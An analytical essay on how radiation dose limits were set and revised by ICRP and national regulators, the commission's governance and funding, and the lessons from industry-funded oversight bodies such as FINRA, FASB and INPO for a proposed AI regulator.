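The accompanying rule is to keep every exposure "as low as reasonably achievable, economic and social factors being taken into account" (ALARA). Suppose ten workers each receive 8 mSv a year and a shield would halve their doses. All ten are already well within the limit, so it gives their employer no reason to buy the shield. But over 20 years the shield would prevent a combined dose of 800 mSv, which under the model means about a 3% chance of preventing one death. ALARA requires the employer to buy it if the cost is reasonable. If doses below 10 mSv a year were harmless, the shield would be a waste of money.

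ALARA lets protection improve as equipment and practice improve, without anyone having to reconsider the limit. According to ICRP, emphasis on ALARA since the 1950s has substantially reduced individual doses. Among the 9,400 workers whose dose records Britain's radiation board kept in 1986, industrial radiographers had the highest average dose, at 1.1 mSv, when the legal limit was 50 mSv.

But a few people can receive doses much higher than the average, and employers can disagree with their workers about what is reasonable. British law therefore added an intermediate check. If a worker received more than 15 mSv in a year, the employer had to investigate whether it was doing enough to restrict exposure, according to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE).

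### The bomb survivors and the 1990 limit

Much of what scientists know about radiation and cancer comes from studies of the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. To calculate the risk, scientists need to know how many extra cancers occurred and what dose each survivor received. In the 1980s physicists recalculated the doses.

In 1987, Dale Preston and Donald Pierce of the Radiation Effects Research Foundation in Hiroshima reported that the revised doses alone raised the estimated cancer risk by a factor of about 1.4. Extending the follow-up to 1985 and including survivors who had been under ten when the bombs fell brought the total increase to about a factor of two. The increase for people of working age was smaller.

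The commission discussed the report that September in Como, Italy, at a meeting of 75 scientists from 20 countries. ICRP's *Statement from the 1987 Como Meeting* (1988) accepted the new doses but left the limits unchanged. The commission had already cut its principal limit for the public from 5 to 1 mSv a year in 1985, and it did not think the new evidence alone was enough to change the limit for workers.

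Two larger scientific questions were still open. One was whether radiation raises a person's normal cancer risk by a constant percentage for life. If it does, many more cancers will appear as the survivors grow old. This pattern fitted breast cancer but not leukaemia, and for many other cancers nobody yet knew. Scientists also disagreed about how far to reduce a risk measured at high doses when applying it to low ones. The commission expected comprehensive reviews within two years and planned to finish revising its recommendations by 1990.

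Until then it relied on ALARA, arguing that employers who applied the principle properly would keep most doses far below the limit, so the decision could wait "without any serious consequences". This was probably true for most workers, but it was less reassuring for anyone whose employer treated the 50 mSv limit as a target.

Britain's National Radiological Protection Board moved faster, issuing interim guidance in November 1987, about two months after Como. It advised that workers should receive no more than 15 mSv a year on average, and that a single site should expose members of the public to no more than 0.5 mSv a year. A minister told Parliament that the board had taken the survivor study "fully into account" (Hansard, 1988).

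The statutory limits did not change with it, as a defence minister confirmed in Hansard (1987). When an MP asked whether the government would reduce the limit from 50 to 15 mSv, another minister referred him to a working group, which first met on 9 December 1987. The government was still consulting in April 1990, according to Hansard (1990).

In November 1990 the international commission adopted a new limit. It had compared what would happen to people who received four different doses in every year of a 47-year career:

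| Dose each year | Chance that radiation causes the worker's death | Average loss of life expectancy at 18 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 mSv | 1.8% | 0.2 years |
| 20 mSv | 3.6% | 0.5 years |
| 30 mSv | 5.3% | 0.7 years |
| 50 mSv | 8.6% | 1.1 years |

ICRP judged 50 mSv a year "probably too high". It decided that nobody should accumulate more than about 1,000 mSv over a career, which led to the average of 20 mSv a year. It called this method "inevitably subjective", because no point in the table separates acceptable risks from unacceptable ones.

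In 1977 the commission set the limit by comparing the risk of radiation work with the risk of accidental death in safe industries. It later found several faults in that method, including that the comparison covered only deaths and that people may not expect the same level of safety in every industry.

The 1977 data implied a 2.9% risk of death from 50 mSv a year for 40 years. The 1990 estimate for 20 mSv a year, scaled to the same period, is about 3.1%. The commission did not use the 1977 figure to choose either limit, but the comparison suggests that cutting the limit from 50 to 20 mSv roughly cancelled out the increase in estimated risk per unit of dose.

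Britain's board had reached a slightly stricter figure three years earlier. Its guidance was easier to issue because it was interim, covered one country and did not change the law. The commission reviewed new data every year but feared that frequent changes to its recommendations would "only cause confusion". Waiting gave the commission better information, which eventually raised the estimated risk by two or three times. The higher estimate confirmed the direction of the board's earlier advice, so the board had not responded to a false alarm.

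### A long review and a late correction

The next general revision took even longer. The commission opened a dialogue in 1999 and published new recommendations in December 2007. During that time a committee of the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019) contributed eight expert reports, seven conferences and four detailed reviews of drafts.

ICRP's *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (2007) replaced those of 1990, but the commission kept the 20 mSv average. The estimate of overall cancer risk had barely changed, although the estimated risk of breast cancer had risen and that of inherited disease had fallen. Evidence had also emerged that doses above about 500 mSv can damage the heart and blood vessels. The commission left these diseases out of its calculation of harm because scientists had no agreed way to estimate the risk at lower doses.

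Eight years is a long time to take to decide against changing a number, but it would be unfair to count all of it as lag if the evidence gave little reason for a change. The limit for the lens of the eye is more worrying. Doctors had known since the early days of X-rays that radiation damages eyes. In 1990 the commission kept a separate limit for the lens of 150 mSv a year because it estimated that only higher annual doses cause cataracts that impair vision, which left no margin if the estimate was too high.

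Later studies found cataracts at lower doses than the commission had assumed. In 2011 it cut the dose limit for the lens of the eye to an average of 20 mSv a year, issuing a separate statement rather than waiting for another general revision. Britain made the same reduction about seven years later, in rules that HSE (2018) set out in its code of practice.

### Where the years went

Choosing the year when evidence became usable requires judgement, and for two of the hazards the choice matters a great deal.

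| Evidence | Usable by | Recommendation changed | Lag | National adoption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burns from X-rays | 1896 | 1928, with a numerical limit in 1934 | 32 years, or 38 to a number | Professional rules in Germany in 1913 and Britain in 1915 |
| Deaths from swallowed radium | 1920s | About 1940 (US committee) | 10 to 20 years | United States used the standard for decades |
| Genetic damage | 1927 in flies, 1956 in official reviews | 1958 | 31 years or 2 | United States still uses 50 mSv a year |
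| Higher cancer risk in bomb survivors | 1987 | 1990 | 3 years | Britain changed its law in 1999; United States kept 50 mSv |
| Cataracts at lower doses | 2000s | 2011 | Up to about 10 years | Britain in 2018 |

Some of the delay before these dates was unavoidable. A child who was nine when the bomb fell on Hiroshima was only 49 in 1985, younger than most people who develop cancer. ICRP attributed the higher risk estimates partly to the extra cancer deaths that researchers found by continuing to follow the survivors. More frequent meetings could not have produced those data sooner. Institutions could, however, keep paying for the follow-up and set cautious limits in the meantime.

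The commission took three years to change its recommendation after the evidence on the survivors became available. Britain's board took months, which suggests that the commission's preference for a single, stable revision caused at least part of its delay.

British law then took much longer than either. In 1991, four years after the board's advice, the government published a code that required a further investigation when a worker's recorded dose reached 75 mSv, which is five years at the board's recommended average. The legal limit did not fall to 20 mSv until the regulations of 1999. If the commission had acted in 1987, the limit might have fallen sooner, but the commission did not control most of the 12 years between the board's guidance and the new limit.

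A recommendation can achieve little unless a regulator adopts it. The US regulator completed a major overhaul of its radiation rules in 1991, the year after the commission cut its recommended limit, but kept the worker limit at 50 mSv. American workers have therefore relied more on ALARA to keep their doses below a level that the commission considers too high.

### Are the limits too strict or too lax?

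No revision since 1934 has loosened the main dose limit for workers. This may be because successive experts underestimated the harm, as they did with cancer among the atomic bomb survivors, or because people came to accept less risk at work. The evidence partly supports both explanations, so the history of revisions cannot prove that today's limits are still too high.

Critics on the other side think the system already demands too much. If radiation is harmless below some threshold dose, employers are spending money to prevent harm that would never occur. In May 2025 President Trump signed an order directing the NRC to reconsider both the linear no-threshold model and ALARA. The order criticised the model as lacking "sound scientific basis", according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). It also asked the NRC to consider "determinate radiation limits", according to the law firm Pillsbury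 (2026).

The Department of Energy has since removed ALARA from the rules for its own reactors and some of its contractors. In July 2026 the NRC proposed doing the same for the commercial industry. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) calls the proposal potentially the most significant revision of the NRC's radiation standards since 1991. It keeps the existing dose limits and the linear no-threshold model, although Greenberg Traurig's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* says it narrows the model's applicability. Public comments closed on 31 August, and AIP reported that officials expected final rules in November.

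The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, defended the plan in the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA*, saying the agency was removing "unnecessary ambiguity". He has a point about the wording, because a plant manager can tell whether a dose exceeds 50 mSv but can argue indefinitely with an inspector over whether reducing a dose from 4 mSv to 3 mSv is reasonable.

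The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* objects that the regulator has confirmed the science behind the model while abandoning the principle that follows from it. This is the stronger argument, because if risk is proportional to dose, a cheap reduction below the limit still prevents harm, and an unclear rule is a reason to define "reasonable" more precisely. The change would also leave American workers with a limit two and a half times the international average.

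How much protection they would lose is uncertain, because plants could keep their current programmes and many probably would. If recorded doses rise toward the limit after the requirement ends, the requirement was probably providing much of that protection.

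## How the radiation commission is chosen, paid and revised

ICRP cannot make any regulator adopt its limits. It is a charity with its main office in Ottawa. Its income was about £690,000 in 2024, and its roughly 360 expert members are volunteers. Governments around the world still base their radiation rules on its advice.

Doctors at the Second International Congress of Radiology founded the commission in 1928 as the International X-ray and Radium Protection Committee. Its early recommendations covered the medical use of X-rays and radium, including equipment design and the lead shielding of rooms, according to Rentetzi in *The Politics of Radiation Protection*. In 1950 the committee reorganised, took its present name and issued its first general recommendations in 13 years. By then governments had military and commercial reasons to care how strict the limits were.

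### A board that elects its successors

A Main Commission of up to 13 people governs the organisation and approves everything it publishes. Four committees of 18 members each work under it, covering radiation effects, dose calculation, medicine, and the practical application of the advice. The committees direct task groups, each of which normally writes a single report. ICRP's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists 31 task groups active at the end of that year.

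Members of the Main Commission and the committees serve four-year terms. ICRP (2025) calls the Main Commission a "self-perpetuating board" because its members elect their own successors. They also choose the committee members. The ICRP received nearly 200 nominations for the committee term that began in July 2013. The Main Commission judged candidates mainly by what they could contribute to its programme of work, but also considered geographical balance, range of experience and the mix of new and continuing members (ICRP, 2013).

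This system does bring in new people. Of the 13 who sat on the Main Commission in mid-2021, only five remained after the 2025 election. But the membership lists in ICRP's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) show that all five who joined in 2025 had served on one of the commission's own committees during the previous term, so the Main Commission had already selected each of them once. Half of the wider membership is in Europe, and only five members are in Africa.

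Self-election protects the commission from outside control, as recommended in the theory of commitment, because no minister, donor or trade association fills its seats. But a scientist who thinks the commission badly overestimates or underestimates the risk can join only with the votes of people who approved the current estimates. If governments appointed the members, such a scientist would get in only when a government wanted one, and governments could also remove members they disliked. Reserving a few seats for nominees of scientific academies would slightly reduce the members' control over who joins without giving that control to ministers.

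### Voluntary money and unpaid time

Between 2020 and 2024 the commission's income ranged from about £577,000 to £755,000 a year, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history* of ICRP. ICRP saved about £326,000 over the first two years, then spent more than it received in each of the next three, by about £133,000 in total.

Governments, industry, public agencies, foundations and individuals fund ICRP through voluntary contributions. These supplied between 72% and 87% of its income in the four years of accounts in its 2025 report, and royalties made up most of the rest. Because giving is voluntary, any supporter could stop after an unwelcome recommendation. If the capture argument is right, this will soften the commission's advice.

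Outsiders cannot easily judge how serious that risk is. The report shows which organisations support the commission, including the Danish radiation protection authority, but its finance page gives only a total for contributions, so readers cannot tell from it whether one donor provides most of the money.

The accounts also omit members' time, which is probably the largest contribution. At a salary of £60,000 a year, two weeks' work by 360 specialists would cost about £830,000, more than the commission's income in 2024. Other organisations also second some of the secretariat's staff, according to ICRP. An employer that disliked a conclusion could decline to release someone for the next meeting without any change appearing in the accounts.

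ICRP has been making more of its publications free to read, which helps people who have to apply them or want to criticise them. If this reduces royalties, the commission will lose some of the income that does not depend on a donor's goodwill. A standards body that wants both free publications and secure independence needs another source of money.

The commission has been a charitable incorporated organisation since March 2016. The Charity Commission's *Governance* entry for it lists policies on conflicts of interest, including those of its trustees, who are the members of the Main Commission. A record of who declared which conflicts, and who then stayed out of a decision, would show whether those policies work.

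### From evidence to law in four steps

Evidence of radiation harm becomes law in four steps, and the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) handles the second. First, the United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) reviews the science. ICRP then recommends limits based on those reviews and other evidence. Next, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) writes international safety standards, which it issues jointly with bodies such as the World Health Organization and the International Labour Organization. Finally, national regulators and legislatures write the rules that employers must obey.

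ICRP's *Constitution of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (1987) sets out this division. The commission considers the principles and quantitative basis for protection, and national bodies decide how to apply them. Members approved the constitution in September 1987, at the Como meeting that left the dose limits unchanged.

Separating the job of estimating risk from the job of writing law makes it easier for a government to reject a policy without disputing the science. The United States, for example, could keep its higher limit while the commission went on recommending a lower one. If one organisation had done both jobs, a government that found the lower limit too expensive would have had a reason to press for a lower risk estimate.

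The drawback is delay, because each body has to consult its own members or public before it acts. In Britain, the last step alone delayed the main worker limit by about nine years and the limit for the lens of the eye by about seven. Some of that delay would have happened under any design, since a legislature has to consult employers even if the advice is perfect.

ICRP had formal relations with 36 organisations in 2024. Their representatives regularly advise the Main Commission and attend committee meetings, and some review drafts or join task groups. This can save time, because an official who has followed the drafting of a recommendation can start preparing the matching standard before the commission publishes. But the same official can also warn the commission that governments will resist a strict limit, and experts who want governments to follow their advice may be tempted to soften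 it.

Rentetzi argues that the IAEA, which she considers primarily a political and diplomatic organisation, gradually took the lead in radiation protection from the WHO, the International Labour Organization and ICRP. She also sees a conflict between parts of the IAEA's work and attempts to reduce the use of nuclear energy. Its director general has told the United Nations General Assembly that nuclear power is part of the solution to the climate crisis. Someone who believes that can still write good safety standards, but a country that distrusts nuclear power has reason to prefer limits recommended by an organisation whose mission doesn't include promoting it.

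### A revision with no finishing date

The commission's general recommendations set out its whole system of protection. It issued ten sets between 1928 and 1966, usually two or three years apart. The gaps then grew to 11, 14 and 16 years, by publication date, and the current set is 19 years old.

The members of the Main Commission and its scientific secretary announced the next revision in *Keeping the ICRP recommendations fit for purpose* (Clement, Rühm and colleagues, 2021). They thought the system had performed well but needed to reflect changes in science and social values, and experience of using it since 2007. Users had asked for clearer language, and the commission wanted to combine the piecemeal changes it had made since then in one consistent document.

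The revision has three stages. The commission identifies the topics that need attention, assigns them to task groups, and then writes new recommendations from the groups' reports. To help choose the topics, it held an online workshop in October 2021 that attracted as many as 1,500 registrations from about 100 countries, according to ICRP's *2022 Annual Report* (2023). By the end of 2023, ICRP considered the first stage essentially complete. The revision was still under way at the end of 2025, and the commission's report on that year gives no date for finishing it. The previous revision took about a decade.

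Some of the questions could change how the commission calculates harm. It measures the harm from a dose with a figure called detriment, which combines the lifetime risks of several cancers, weighted by their severity, with an allowance for inherited disease. Clement and colleagues raise the possibility of separate figures for males and females of different ages. These would show more clearly that the same dose is more dangerous to a young child than to an adult, and that the risk to older people is low.

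The commission is also considering whether detriment should include diseases other than cancer. A task group is now studying diseases of the heart and blood vessels, which the commission left out in 2007. If the next general recommendations include them, they will have been left out for at least 19 years. The delay will have done almost no harm if low doses turn out to do little damage to the heart.

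Other changes could make protection less demanding. Clement and colleagues complain that people too often reduce the optimisation of protection to ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable"). They do not want employers to always seek the lowest possible dose, and they suggest more guidance on decisions about doses well within the normal variation in natural radiation. Employers who think they spend too much on reducing tiny doses will welcome this, but people who suspect industry influence will want to know exactly how the final text defines "reasonable".

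A task group's draft goes to the relevant committee and then to the Main Commission. The commission sends most drafts to several organisations and individual experts for criticism, and posts every draft online for public comment. Consultation can expose mistakes that a small group would miss, but the commission decides which comments to accept.

### Regulators, weapons and a small profession

Critics object to who the commission's members are as well as how it selects them. Clement and colleagues list the affiliations of everyone who was on the Main Commission in 2021. The grouping below is approximate because one member gave both a university and a public health agency.

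| Main affiliation in 2021 | Members |
| --- | --- |
| Government agency for health, radiation or nuclear safety | 5 |
| University, including one retired member | 3 |
| Research institute in health or biology | 2 |
| Research institute for nuclear or electric power | 2 |
| ICRP itself | 1 |

The two members from power research worked for the China Institute of Atomic Energy and the Electric Power Research Institute, an American organisation that electric utilities fund. The commission also held joint workshops with the World Nuclear Association, the nuclear industry's trade body, in 2023, 2024 and 2025.

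This matters even if everyone has acted honestly. People who spend their careers supervising reactors and hospitals may come to see radiation as a manageable problem, and they know how a stricter limit would burden their colleagues. Their influence is more worrying because choosing a limit takes a value judgement as well as science, as the commission acknowledged in 1990. Radiation experts know more than other people about how many deaths a dose will cause, but that gives them no special authority to decide how many are acceptable. A nuclear worker or a cancer patient might reasonably choose a different limit.

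History also supports the critics. Rentetzi describes how the US Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that built the country's nuclear weapons, tried to play down the dangers of radiation and kept research on them secret. The studies it sponsored were often meant to prove that work at sites such as Oak Ridge was relatively harmless. After the war, experts from the United States, Canada and Britain held three conferences to agree on new protection standards. Their governments had accepted that radiation was dangerous, but also needed common standards so that work in military laboratories and the new nuclear industry could continue.

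A dispute at the WHO shows more directly how a funder can influence advice. Its first director general, Brock Chisholm, wanted to treat radiation protection as part of a human right to health. In an essay that Rentetzi introduces, the historian Linda Richards argues that his approach failed because American models of risk dominated the discussion. Scientists working for the US Atomic Energy Commission set the agenda, and the United States, as the WHO's main funder, could discipline the organisation's experts. This does not prove that donors have disciplined ICRP, but voluntary funding makes this kind of pressure possible.

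In a profession this small, individuals could also have great influence. *Lauriston Taylor* (Dimitrokali and Rentetzi, 2025) describes the American physicist as a pivotal figure in the history of radiation protection. A respected figure can help experts agree quickly, but outsiders may then find it hard to tell whether the others were persuaded or merely deferred.

Weapons programmes have also produced much of the evidence, through plutonium production as well as the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In 2024 the commission and the US Department of Energy, which is responsible for American nuclear weapons, jointly presented the results of a long-running health research programme in the southern Urals, where the Soviet Union made plutonium. One member of the Main Commission until 2025 worked at a biophysics institute in the same region. The commission can hardly ignore these studies, because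 few other groups have received such large doses. But it can reduce its dependence on the agencies involved by asking for the underlying records and encouraging outside scientists to reanalyse them.

This evidence makes influence plausible, but it does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. Strong capture is unlikely, since the main limit for workers has only become stricter. Weak capture is harder to exclude, because industry influence could have made the reductions smaller or later than they should have been. Sievert's 1952 objection about Swedish concrete shows that economic worries could enter the discussion without any company taking part.

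People who think radiation limits are too strict can also object that the commission is a closed circle. They can argue that specialists whose careers depend on radiation protection have little reason to conclude that low doses need less of it. The two groups of critics can't both be right about whether the limits are too strict or too lax, but either could be right that the commission would be slow to notice the error.

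### The commission for radio waves and light

A sister organisation, the International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection (ICNIRP), recommends limits for weaker kinds of radiation, including the radio waves from mobile phones. Its members are also volunteers who face election every four years. ICNIRP says they represent neither their countries nor their employers. It requires them to declare their personal interests and publishes each declaration alongside the member's profile, so readers can check a member's ties instead of relying on a general statement about independence.

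The route to membership is again narrow. ICNIRP publishes an open call for nominations, but the nominations come from sitting members, public bodies for radiation protection, and the International Radiation Protection Association and its member societies. The commission then holds the election at its own annual meeting, which for the 2020 to 2024 term took place in Munich in November 2019, according to ICNIRP's *Commission 2020-2024*.

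Rules about financial interests therefore address only part of the problem. A member may take no money from a phone company and still share assumptions with everyone who nominated and elected the other members. Stricter disclosure of financial interests would not reveal those assumptions. Bringing in qualified people from outside the profession would be more likely to expose them.

### What slowed the commission, and what cost it trust

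The commission's habit of combining changes into one large revision is the practice most clearly linked to delay. It delayed the response to the bomb-survivor evidence, whereas the commission needed only a separate statement to lower the dose limit for the lens of the eye. The current revision covers dozens of topics, so the slowest could hold up the others unless the commission again publishes urgent changes separately. The commission avoided separate changes because they make the advice harder to follow, but a consolidated edition every few years would solve much of that problem.

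A small budget and unpaid members probably slow the work too, though the evidence for this is weaker. The commission issued general recommendations most often in its first four decades, when they covered far less. This suggests that the growth of the system explains much of the longer interval between recommendations since then. More paid staff might help with drafting, but they would not settle disagreements about radiation's effects on the heart or what counts as a reasonable precaution.

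Self-election, legal form and conflict-of-interest rules have mostly affected trust in the commission. In 1987, Britain's radiation board drew on the same profession and studies as the commission but moved much faster. Experts from this small profession could evidently act quickly when their institution was willing to issue interim advice, so opening up the commission's membership would probably not have brought the 1990 decision forward by much.

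The lens of the eye may be an exception. An outsider with a vote might have questioned the estimate behind the old limit sooner, although nobody can show that one would have.

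## Bodies paid for by the industries they oversee: brokers, accountants and nuclear operators

The radiation commission depends on donations, which any donor can stop. Three American organisations also get their money from the industries they affect, but on terms that make it much harder for a company to stop paying. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) polices stockbrokers, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes the rules for company accounts, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects nuclear power stations. Hassabis modelled his proposed AI body on FINRA, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026).

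### Brokers who cannot resign

FINRA is a not-for-profit self-regulatory organisation that oversees about 3,200 firms and 630,000 of their staff. By law, almost every firm that trades securities for the American public must belong, so a firm that resigned in protest would have to give up its business.

FINRA bases its fees mainly on a firm's size, including its revenue, trading volume, staff and branches. FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) puts its regulatory fees at $991 million for 2025, after rebates, or 60% of operating revenue. Most of the rest came from services such as licensing exams and from contract work for other regulators. Member firms had $776.8 billion in revenue that year, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA industry snapshot shows broker headcount growth as dual registration dominates*, so regulatory fees cost them about $1.30 per $1,000 of revenue.

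FINRA also has about $2.3 billion in investments, mainly from selling its stake in the Nasdaq stock exchange between 2000 and 2006. These would cover roughly 16 months of spending at the 2025 rate, and few standards bodies could operate that long without income.

Politicians can still put pressure on the fees. FINRA has to file any change with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, which publishes it for comment. In 2024 FINRA's board unanimously approved an increase to support its work from 2025 through 2029. Trading then boomed, and the board returned $50 million of the 2024 fees and $100 million of the 2025 fees (Barnes 2026, *FINRA returns US$100 million to members, 17 months after announcing fee hike*). Days after FINRA announced the second rebate, US Senator Hagerty objected that it had partly based the increase on the cost of enforcing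 SEC proposals that the SEC later withdrew (Hagerty 2026, *Sen. Hagerty Letter to FINRA*).

Public governors must outnumber industry governors on FINRA's board. Nguyen and colleagues report a worry about "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest and the board's priorities shift accordingly. For example, a public governor might take on advisory work that depends on the industry's goodwill. Counting the public seats would not reveal this. Employees of member firms also sit on FINRA's committees and can help judge some disciplinary cases. They bring knowledge that outsiders lack, along with the bias that theory predicts.

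The SEC can approve or reject most of FINRA's rules, inspects its work and hears appeals against its penalties. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, audits how well the SEC oversees FINRA. FINRA can write a rule quickly, but the rule usually takes effect only after the SEC approves it. FINRA completed more than 30 updates to its rules and guidance in 2025.

### FINRA's record

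In 2025 FINRA barred 187 people from the industry, suspended 235, expelled one firm and ordered $17.1 million in restitution to customers. Its annual report puts fines at $77.6 million, whereas FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* gives $74.2 million. FINRA budgets as if it will collect no fines and ignores fines when setting pay, so its staff have little financial reason to punish firms too often. But it can spend the money on equipment and education, so a weaker incentive remains.

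FINRA's disciplinary cases fell from 552 in 2024 to 431 in 2025, according to a law firm's count in InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). The number had already been falling for a decade. The decline may reflect better behaviour by brokers or less scrutiny by FINRA. FINRA has also expanded a programme that lets firms fix problems informally, which would reduce the count without any change in behaviour.

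Two frauds are better evidence of what a regulator like FINRA can miss. Both began under its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange in 2007 to form FINRA.

Bernard Madoff, who had held senior posts at FINRA's predecessor, NASD, confessed in December 2008 to running an enormous Ponzi scheme, in which he paid earlier investors with later investors' money. NASD supervised his firm's brokerage business, but he ran the fraud through the firm's investment advisory business, which was the SEC's responsibility. NASD missed chances to notice that something was wrong, but the larger failure was by the SEC, the public regulator, which had received detailed warnings for years and did not uncover the fraud.

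NASD had less excuse in the case of Allen Stanford, whose brokerage sold customers certificates of deposit from his own bank in Antigua. A review ordered by FINRA's board after the fraud collapsed in 2009 found that NASD had received credible warnings about the certificates between 2003 and 2005. Staff doubted they had authority over the certificates because a foreign bank had issued them, and they did not pursue the matter far enough. A frontier AI body could face a similar problem if a developer moved risky work into an affiliate that the rules did not mention.

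FINRA's power to expel firms is now in legal doubt. When it tried to expel Alpine Securities through a fast-track procedure, the firm argued that a private body could not exercise government power in this way. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA could not expel Alpine before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because the firm might go out of business while it waited. The court left some constitutional questions about FINRA open. The ruling shows that a private body with compulsory membership may need government review before it can impose its heaviest penalty, even when delay is dangerous.

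### Accountants, stock options and a levy

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes the accounting standards that American listed companies must follow because the SEC recognises them, but it does not enforce them itself. Until 2002 it relied on sales of its publications and on voluntary contributions, many from companies and accounting firms with a stake in its decisions.

In 1993 the Financial Accounting Standards Board proposed requiring companies to deduct the value of employee stock options from their reported profits. These options give employees the right to buy their company's shares at a fixed price. At the time, a company could pay its staff largely in options and report almost no cost. Under the proposed rule, a company that made $100 million before counting $30 million worth of options would have reported a profit of $70 million.

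Technology companies and the large accounting firms fought the proposal. In May 1994 the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a non-binding resolution against it. A bill introduced later that year would have required the SEC to approve every new accounting standard, ending much of FASB's independence. FASB gave way in December. Its 1995 standard encouraged companies to deduct the cost of options but let them disclose it in a footnote instead, which nearly all of them did.

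SEC chairman Arthur Levitt had urged FASB to retreat, which he later called probably his biggest mistake in the job. The SEC should have protected FASB, but it was also afraid of Congress.

The accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom then led Congress to pass the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, which replaced the voluntary contributions with a levy on listed companies. According to the SEC, the levy was meant to give FASB an "independent, stable source of funding". FASB reopened the question of stock options in 2003. In December 2004, eleven years after its first proposal, it issued a standard requiring companies to deduct the cost of options from their profits.

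Under the law, reproduced in OpenJurist's *15 USC 7219*, each company pays a share of the levy equal to its average market value over the previous year divided by the combined value of all the companies that pay. If the levy were $24 million and the payers were worth $60 trillion together, a company worth $600 billion would pay $240,000 and one worth $600 million would pay $240, so no company would have much to gain by fighting over its share.

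The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees auditors, charges companies a levy and collects a parallel one for the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB). The PCAOB's levy generally exempts companies worth $75 million or less, according to its *Accounting Support Fee*. Investment funds mostly own shares in companies that already pay, so charging funds at the same rate would count the same value twice, according to the SEC's *PCAOB Rulemaking*. The 2003 rules therefore sorted payers into four classes.

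FASB's parent foundation, FAF, paid about $209,000 a year to collect the levy in 2014 and 2015, according to its *Management's Discussion and Analysis*. That was less than 1% of the roughly $24 million the levy raised each year.

The government still has some control over FASB's funding, even though it comes from a levy. The SEC reviews the amount every year and found the 2026 fee "fair and reasonable", according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps FASB Accounting Fees Steady for 2026* (2026). The levy also cannot exceed FASB's recoverable expenses, which limits how much FASB can save for a dispute. The White House budget office decided that automatic federal spending cuts applied to the levy, although the money comes from private companies.

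### Did the levy make the difference?

FASB's funding changed from voluntary contributions to a compulsory levy between its failed first attempt to make companies deduct the cost of options and its success in 2004. The levy may not explain that success, because the scandals between the two attempts changed much more than the funding. Hundreds of companies had started deducting the cost voluntarily, partly to reassure investors, and the international accounting board required it ten months before FASB did.

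The decisive threat in 1994 was also political. A levy would have stopped companies from withdrawing donations, but it would not have changed any senator's vote. In July 2004 the House of Representatives passed a bill to weaken the new rule, much as the Senate had tried to stop the old one. The Senate never voted on the bill, but if it had become law, FASB's secure income would not have saved the rule.

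Events in 2009 make it even harder to give the levy most of the credit. During the financial crisis, banks complained that FASB's rules forced them to value their assets at prices from a collapsed market. At a hearing on 12 March, members of Congress told FASB's chairman that they would legislate if FASB did not act quickly. FASB relaxed its guidance on 2 April, even though it had had the levy for more than six years.

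The 2009 change shows that pressure from Congress could still make FASB reverse course within three weeks. The new rule was not necessarily worse, since some economists thought it was sensible because prices in a panic can be misleading. The levy probably helped by removing one source of pressure, but the scandals look more important to the outcome in 2004. A standards body that wants protection from legislators needs more than a levy, such as public support or a regulator willing to defend it.

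### Nuclear operators as each other's hostages

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 made American power companies afraid that another operator's accident could close their own plants. That December they created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company licensed to run or build a commercial nuclear power station in the United States has always belonged to it.

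INPO is a good test of whether industry control always produces weak oversight, because few industries control their overseer more tightly. Its board consists of its own chief executive and the heads of companies it inspects. The board also approves the annual dues, which provide most of INPO's budget of about $110 million. INPO has 22 members, so each pays about $5 million on average. An advisory council of outsiders cannot overrule the board.

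INPO described its methods in *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), which it helped the NRC, the nuclear regulator, to prepare. Inspectors visit each plant about every two years. Large peer reviews, which usually involve 18 to 25 experts, alternate with smaller visits. The team studies the plant's data before arriving. On site, it observes work and watches operators handle simulated emergencies, then scores the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

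Many of INPO's inspectors work for other power companies. In 2025 INPO expected to borrow about 650 people for short assignments, and loaned and liaison employees make up about a third of its technical staff. These inspectors can recognise a badly run control room, and they take useful ideas back to their own plants. But they may hesitate to criticise a company whose staff will inspect their own plant next year.

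INPO counters this reluctance with peer pressure. Around 2010 its president gathered the companies' chief executives in a private room each year and told them every plant's score. An executive whose plant had scored 4 had to explain why on the spot. At the dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants that had scored 1.

Outsiders do not see the scores. Members must keep INPO's reports confidential and are expected to avoid using them in lawsuits. INPO argues that staff will speak frankly only if they know that nobody will use their words against the company. That is plausible, but secrecy also stops the public from checking whether the inspectors were too lenient. Ideastream Public Media (2002) could tell its listeners about INPO's report on serious corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio only because someone leaked it that year.

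### Insurance, liability and the regulator behind INPO

Plants with good INPO scores also pay less for insurance from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders that covers damage to plants. NEIL requires a plant's owner to belong to INPO or show that it has arranged equivalent oversight, which no owner had tried to do by 2011. The rating agency AM Best says NEIL "essentially underwrites the entire nuclear utility property insurance coverage in the United States" (quoted in Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed*, 2024). INPO membership is formally voluntary, but a company that left would struggle to insure a multibillion-dollar plant.

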